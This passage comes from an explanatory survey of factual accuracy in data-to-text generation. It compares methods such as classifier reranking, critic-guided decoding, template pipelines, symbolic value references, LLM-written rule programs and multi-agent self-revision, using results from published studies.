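With five examples, LLaDA's BLEU almost doubled from 11.3 to 22.0, but its entailment score fell from 0.78 to 0.52. Fine-tuning gave the best BLEU in the study, 24.2, but also LLaDA's lowest entailment score. When Merimi and colleagues compared individual texts, the BLEU gain from fine-tuning was not significant, but the fall in entailment with one example was significant.

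They also marked 30 texts per model by hand, all written with three examples in the prompt. A text could have more than one kind of error.

| Model | Faithful | Entity substitution | Off topic or repeats the prompt | Other unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-Neo | 0% | 14% | 30% | 20% |
| LLaDA | 47% | 23% | 10% | 40% |
| LLaDA, fine-tuned | 27% | 40% | 10% | 37% |

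The fall from 47% to 27% is a drop from 14 texts to 8, which could be chance. The other figures are rough too. GPT-Neo had no faithful texts, yet its error percentages add up to only 64%.

Some of the "substituted" names were not in the input. Merimi and colleagues kept only ToTTo's highlighted cells, and for one film the input gave just the year 2016, the title *Kids in Love* and the role of Evelyn. The reference names the actress, Alma Jodorowsky. LLaDA wrote Maisie Williams and the fine-tuned version wrote Colin Hanks, which are both extrinsic hallucinations by the definitions used here.

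This may also explain part of the fall in entailment. If the worked examples and training texts name actors whom their inputs do not mention, LLaDA learns to add a name, much as a model learns to add a nationality from WikiBio's references. Removing the rest of the table would then have reintroduced the divergence between input and text that ToTTo's annotators worked to remove.

The high score without examples is also doubtful, because an entailment model can score a text highly for repeating the table almost word for word, even if the text hardly describes it. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) found that simple word overlap with the source did about as well as trained faithfulness measures for summaries, and that those measures may rely on this overlap. GPT-2 without examples scored 0.52, the same as LLaDA with five, although none of GPT-2's hand-marked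 texts were faithful. Since Merimi and colleagues marked only texts written with three examples, nobody knows whether LLaDA's factual accuracy fell as the number of examples grew.

The study provides little evidence on whether diffusion models are better than models that write from left to right, because the models it compared also differ in other ways. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo date from 2019 and 2021 and have 0.1 and 1.3 billion parameters. LLaDA, the diffusion model, is newer and larger, and had also been trained to follow instructions.

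### When accuracy and fluency improve together

Accuracy and fluency tend to rise together when a model handles some inputs much better than others. Xiao and Wang sorted their system's ToTTo sentences by average uncertainty and had people judge the top, middle and bottom 5%.

| Uncertainty | Fluent | Faithful | Covers less than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 46% | 41% | 79% |
| Medium | 87% | 79% | 35% |
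| Low | 100% | 99% | 22% |

Models tend to produce readable and correct sentences from inputs they have learned to describe well, and confusing inputs lead to both awkward wording and factual errors. This probably also explains why the critic improved both the fluency and the accuracy of BART's output. A fifth of BART's texts read badly without the critic, and a word that doesn't fit the data often doesn't fit the sentence either.

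A trade-off between fluency and accuracy is more likely when the text is already fluent and the model lacks a fact. The decoder must then either guess plausibly or omit the fact. Omission can still produce a fluent sentence. For example, confident decoding produced only that the footballer Rohan Robertson played in the Victorian Football League, without inventing a club. But if the model has already written "is a", omitting the next word leaves the sentence incomplete. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a decoding method that improved both qualities, but for text based on external knowledge rather than tables.

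A model that rarely adds unsupported facts can also leave out facts in its input. Anders (2021), in *Controlling Hallucination while Generating Text from Structured Data*, had people check 114 WebNLG texts from a fine-tuned T5. Only four (3.5%) contained hallucinations, but 42 of the 85 fluent texts did not match their data, mostly because of omissions. The hallucination rate alone would therefore make the model look far more accurate than it was. Anders suggests that models differ in how much they include, with some adding too much and others leaving too much out. The training texts may also be partly responsible, since only half of the references were both fluent and faithful.

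## Checking and constraining the output

A developer who can't retrain a model can still control which of its texts reach the reader. Software can reject a text that fails a check, repair it, or let the model write only some parts of each sentence. These methods also work on a model that learned to make errors from its reference texts, but they depend on how well the check detects errors.

### Reranking finished texts

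Harkous and colleagues called their GPT-2 system DataTuner. It works in three steps:

1. A fine-tuned GPT-2 writes by beam search and keeps the five most probable texts.
2. A classifier reads each text alongside the data and labels it accurate, omission, repetition, hallucination or value error.
3. Texts with the label "accurate" move to the top. GPT-2's own probabilities settle any ties.

The classifier is a RoBERTa model. To train it, Harkous and colleagues automatically made examples of bad texts by damaging the reference texts. They deleted the shortest sentence (omission), copied a sentence to another place (repetition), inserted a sentence from a different reference (hallucination), or replaced a value with another from the same data (value error).

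On the Herons table, the last kind of damage would change "Okoro scored 24 points" to "Okoro scored 15 points". This is a useful training example because a check for words that aren't in the table would not catch it. But none of the four kinds of damage would produce "Okoro scored 27 points" or "Brandt outscored Okoro", so the classifier has to generalise to detect those errors.

On damaged texts, the classifier had an F1 score of 97% to 98%. Two of the researchers then labelled 480 human and system texts as accurate or not, and the classifier's labels matched theirs on 87.5% to 92.5% of the texts, depending on the dataset. On the three datasets that had a hand-written script, the script's labels matched theirs on 73% to 88%. The researchers deliberately included many texts on which the script and the classifier disagreed, so these figures don't measure the classifier's accuracy on typical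 output.

The next table shows the effect of adding reranking to the same generator. Crowdworkers compared 150 texts per dataset with a human reference, and the classifier labelled the whole test set. ViGGO is a dataset of conversations about video games.

| Texts accurate | People, no reranking | People, reranking | Classifier, no reranking | Classifier, reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMR | 77.3% | 78.0% | 70.5% | 81.8% |
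| WebNLG | 80.0% | 84.0% | 81.4% | 91.7% |
| Cleaned E2E | 90.7% | 92.0% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| ViGGO | 82.7% | 86.0% | 92.8% | 97.2% |

Reranking increased the number of texts that people judged accurate by 14, out of 600 texts. The gain was much larger by the classifier's labels, especially on AMR, where it was 11.3 points, while people judged only one more text in 150 accurate. But the classifier had also chosen those texts, so whenever it wrongly labels a bad candidate as accurate, that candidate moves to the top and counts as a success.

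On WebNLG, marking each of GPT-2's input tokens as part of a subject, relation or object helped more than the reranker did. It raised the crowdworkers' figure from 72% to 80%, but it requires training the generator differently.

### When every candidate is wrong

A reranker can only choose among the texts it receives. If all five wrongly give Okoro 27 points, even a perfect classifier can't correct the error, and DataTuner still outputs the most probable of the five.

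How often all the candidates are wrong depends on how much they differ. Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time and produces five candidates for each input. If the candidates were independent, all five would be wrong for 0.2⁵ of inputs, or about one in 3,000. But if the generator always describes 80% of inputs correctly and always fails on the rest, all five are wrong for one input in five, and reranking doesn't improve accuracy. Beam search tends toward the second case because its candidates often share most of their words.

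Without reranking, DataTuner's classifier labelled 18.6% of the WebNLG texts as inaccurate. Reranking puts candidates labelled "accurate" ahead of the others, but 8.3% of the texts were still labelled inaccurate, so none of the five candidates for those inputs had passed. By this estimate, the beam contained an acceptable alternative in slightly more than half of the cases that needed one. On AMR, it did so in fewer than four cases in ten.

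Anders rebuilt this design with T5 and got more varied candidates by training the generator five times and taking one text from each copy. The five copies had PARENT scores between 31.1 and 34.9, averaging 33.2. The texts that the classifier selected scored 36.1, higher than the best single copy, but this method required training and running five models.

Anders also looked at the classifier's mistakes. It tended to confuse accurate texts with omissions and value errors, which are all fairly short. It also tended to confuse hallucinations with repetitions, which are both longer because the software had added a sentence. It therefore seems to have relied partly on length. The classifier also accepted a text stating that the ship AIDAstella "was completed on March 11th 2013", when the data gave 16 March as its christening date.

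A developer can also use the labels to hold back texts that fail, which may be better than publishing the least bad of five. Another option is to repair them. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) inserted labelled errors into answers to financial questions and trained small language models to find and correct them. Their best model, Phi-4, detected errors better than OpenAI's o3, and a version with 4 billion parameters came close. Such an editor can supply a number missing from all the candidates, but it can also introduce a new error.

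### Checking each word

Lango and Dušek's critic-driven decoding acts earlier than reranking, using a classifier (the critic) to rescore likely next words while the model is still writing. Suppose a model has written "Mila Brandt scored" and gives "24" a slightly higher probability than the correct "15". All five texts in a beam search could continue with "24", so a reranker might have no text with the right number to choose. The critic can rank "15" above "24" before the model writes either.

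The critic checks only the five most probable next words, so it can't select a correct number that ranks sixth. It was unreliable on very short openings, so Lango and Dušek increased its influence gradually over the first five tokens. It also can't predict whether an unfinished text will omit a fact, because the fact may still appear later. This fits the results for BART on WebNLG, where the critics reduced major hallucinations but had no consistent effect on omissions.

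The benefit was larger for longer inputs. The simplest critic lowered the rate of major hallucinations by 10 points across all inputs, by 15 for inputs with three or more triples, and by 20 for those with five or more, though few of the 100 inputs can have been that long. This critic changed about two-thirds of all outputs, usually by replacing four or five words.

Lango and Dušek trained five critics, each with a different source of examples of wrong words. Random words from other texts worked well, and so did likely continuations from a language model that had not seen the data. Surprisingly, examples from the fine-tuned BART, whose mistakes the critic has to prevent, lowered the rate of major hallucinations only from 40% to 37%, probably because many of BART's alternatives were correct wordings that the training labelled as wrong.

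### Templates with neural merging

A stricter design uses templates to state the facts and a language model only to join the resulting sentences. For example, a template turns the triple "Allen Forrest, genre, pop music" into "Allen Forrest performs pop music." A list of such sentences is accurate if the templates are, but tedious to read.

Kasner and Dušek (2020), in *Data-to-Text Generation with Iterative Text Editing*, build the text one fact at a time. They use a template to turn each fact into a sentence. An editing model then merges that sentence into the text by keeping words, deleting them or inserting phrases from a list of 100, so it has little scope to invent a name. A program discards every version that lacks a name or value from the input, and GPT-2 picks the most natural of the rest. If none is left, the program adds the template sentence unchanged.

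This guarantees that every name and value in the input appears in the text, but not that the relations between them are correct, because a version with a missing or wrong verb can still pass. The program also fell back on the plain template in 28% of steps on WebNLG and 54% on E2E. Some results were stiff or odd, such as a statement that Albert Jennings Fountain "was born in New York City, Staten Island".

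A later system, described in *Neural Pipeline for Zero-Shot Data-to-Text Generation* (Kasner and Dušek, 2022), used three pre-trained models to order the sentences, group them and rewrite each group as fluent text. Kasner and Dušek trained the models for these tasks on 934,000 Wikipedia paragraphs that other software had split into simple sentences, which kept the divergent references in the data-to-text datasets out of the training. People still had to write a template for each of WebNLG's 354 relations.

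The table compares the BLEU scores of both systems with DataTuner's.

| System | WebNLG | Cleaned E2E |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 templates alone | 27.7 | 20.7 |
| 2020 templates, merged | 35.3 | 25.2 |
| 2022 templates alone | 37.2 | 24.2 |
| 2022 templates, merged | 43.2 | 35.9 |
| DataTuner | 52.4 | 43.6 |

BLEU gives lower scores to plain but correct wording, so the manual check of the 2022 system is more informative. In 100 E2E texts, the researchers found no factual errors and 17 faults of grammar or style. In 100 WebNLG texts, they found two hallucinations, two omissions and 37 incorrectly merged facts, which are also hallucinations under the definition used here. For example, given a person's birthplace and occupation, the model might write that the person worked in their birthplace.

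Sentences are safe to combine in E2E because every fact in an input is about the same restaurant, but a WebNLG input can include facts about several people and places. An entailment check flagged hallucinations in only 7% of the system's WebNLG texts, so it probably missed most of the bad merges. Kasner and Dušek had used the same kind of check to filter the training data, so the errors it misses would have stayed in that data.

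### References in place of values

A large language model can write the sentences and leave only the values to software. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a reference such as `okoro.points` wherever a value belonged, and a program filled in the value. This resembles delexicalisation, except that the model's input includes the values, so it can compare them to determine who scored more. A reference can also contain a calculation, such as the sum of two cells.

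The program can't misquote a cell, but the model can still refer to the wrong one. Three of the researchers checked the references in reports on 20 RotoWire games and found that 99.8% of GPT-3.5's and 99.5% of GPT-4's were correct. At the lower rate, all 40 references in a report would be correct about 82% of the time, if errors are independent. A simple program that searched a finished report for matching values found the right cell less than half the time, because the same number often occurs in several cells.

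The words between the references do not have this protection. "Okoro led the Herons with 7 rebounds" could have a correct reference for the 7 and still be false if a teammate had more.

Quality fell slightly on this difficult dataset. Given one worked example, GPT-4 scored 9.1 BLEU with ordinary text and 7.0 with references. It scored 8.3 when it first wrote ordinary text and then inserted the references, but 2% of those reports failed to display. On short biographies of fictional people, however, the references raised GPT-4's BLEU. Human checkers also needed about 20% less time to verify a text with references.

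In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), the model attaches each number to a claim about the data, and the display software checks it under a stated rule, such as exact equality or permitted rounding. A number that fails the check, or that the model never attached to a claim, appears as unverified. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) uses fixed rules to inflect inserted German names, turning "Fehling" into "Fehlings" where the sentence needs a genitive. This avoids the risk of a neural network misspelling the name while inflecting it.

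*EpiNarrate* (2026) extends the idea to comparisons, which references alone leave to the model. It describes projections of how an epidemic might develop under different conditions. Software generates every valid comparison between the scenarios and selects the notable ones before a language model writes the text. This limits the system's range because someone must define in advance which comparisons are valid, and the tests covered only scenarios that combine a few conditions in a regular grid.

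### Programs that a language model writes

A language model can also write a program that then generates the text without it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) showed Llama 3 one WebNLG training example at a time and asked for Python code that would turn the triples into the reference text. They kept the code if its output was within a few characters of the reference. This produced 3,408 rules in under seven hours, and Llama 3 added about 110,000 more from examples it had generated itself.

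*LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* has several agents write a program without reference texts. They divide the work as a software team would. One invents test cases, one designs the program, one writes the functions and one analyses failures. They continue until the program passes every test or they reach a limit on the number of rounds.

Experts marked the faults in both systems' texts for 75 WebNLG inputs in the first study and 100 in the second. The figures are percentages of texts.

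| System | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Omissions | Poor grammar or hard to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | | | |
| Fine-tuned BART | 33 | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| Prompted Llama 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 19 |
| Rules by Llama 3 | 13 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| *Second study* | | | | |
| Prompted Llama 3.3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 22 |
| Program by GPT-4.1 agents | 0 | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The 13% in the first study shows that fixed rules don't guarantee accuracy. If a rule contains an unsupported phrase, the program will write that phrase every time it uses the rule. Warczyński and colleagues suspect that some of the errors came from the examples Llama 3 had invented, whose texts may have contained hallucinations. The second system may have done better because it had no references to imitate, but it also used a stronger model. Finding no hallucinations in 100 texts is consistent with a true rate of up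 to about 3%.

People can trace a program's errors to the code that caused them. Two software engineers took less than ten seconds on average to find the line of code behind a given word, and they corrected all the omissions that the experts had found, most of them in under five minutes each. The program also generated text for the whole WebNLG test set in seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while BART took about four minutes on a graphics card.

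These programs handle a narrow range of inputs. For a relation without a rule, the first system prints the subject, relation and object in a row. The second works only with relations from the knowledge graph it was built for, and some of its programs failed on unfamiliar date formats. WebNLG also requires the text to include every fact in the input, so neither study shows whether such a program could select the facts that belong in a match report.

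On the GEM task, a Llama 3.3 judge flagged unsupported additions in 6.9% of the GPT-4.1 program's texts for counterfactual inputs, compared with 3.4% for factual inputs. It also rated only 52% of the counterfactual texts as grammatical, compared with 73% of the factual ones. A program has no memorised facts that could conflict with the data, so at least part of this decline probably comes from the judge scoring false statements more harshly. The same effect may have contributed to the rise in unsupported additions that the judge reported for prompted Llama 3.3, from 2.7% to 20.9%.

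### Models that check and revise their own text

A large model can draft a text, check it for errors and revise it without a specially trained classifier. Osuji, Timoney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multi-Agents the new Pipeline Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems?*, divided the work among GPT-4.1 agents that ordered the facts, grouped them into sentences and wrote the text. Other GPT-4.1 agents checked the result of each stage and could send it back with comments, with a limit of three attempts. The researchers compared this system with GPT-4.1 doing the whole task at once from a single prompt with five worked examples.

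Three of the researchers rated 100 WebNLG texts from each system on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which system had produced each one.

| | No additions | No omissions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 6.98 | 6.97 | 6.94 |
| Agents with checking and revision | 6.97 | 6.98 | 6.96 |
| Human reference texts | 6.94 | 6.97 | 6.75 |

Checking and revision made no significant difference, but there was hardly anything to correct, since the 100 texts averaged 6.98 out of 7. Osuji and colleagues also warn that GPT-4.1 may have seen WebNLG in training. The study doesn't show how many errors the inspecting agents caught or introduced, because it reports ratings rather than error rates and compares two systems rather than the same drafts before and after revision.

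Revision can do harm when the drafts are good. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a checker flags 80% of faulty texts and 10% of correct ones, and revision repairs 90% of the faulty texts it receives but spoils 10% of the correct ones.

| Faulty drafts in 100 | Repaired | Newly spoiled | Faulty after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.27 |

The same checker removes almost two-thirds of the errors from a weak model's texts but adds errors to a strong one's. False alarms are a realistic concern, since LLM judges have often marked harmless rounding as an error.

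A model may also repeat its own mistake when it checks its draft. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) raises this objection to self-correction in general and argues for combining outside evidence with several kinds of check. In one existing technique, the model turns its draft into questions and answers them independently before revising. For the Herons, it would ask how many rebounds Brandt had and look up the answer, rather than judge whether "Okoro led in rebounds" seems right. *MARCH* (2026) trains the writer and the checker in separate roles with different information, so the checker has to compare each claim with the evidence and can't just approve a plausible text.
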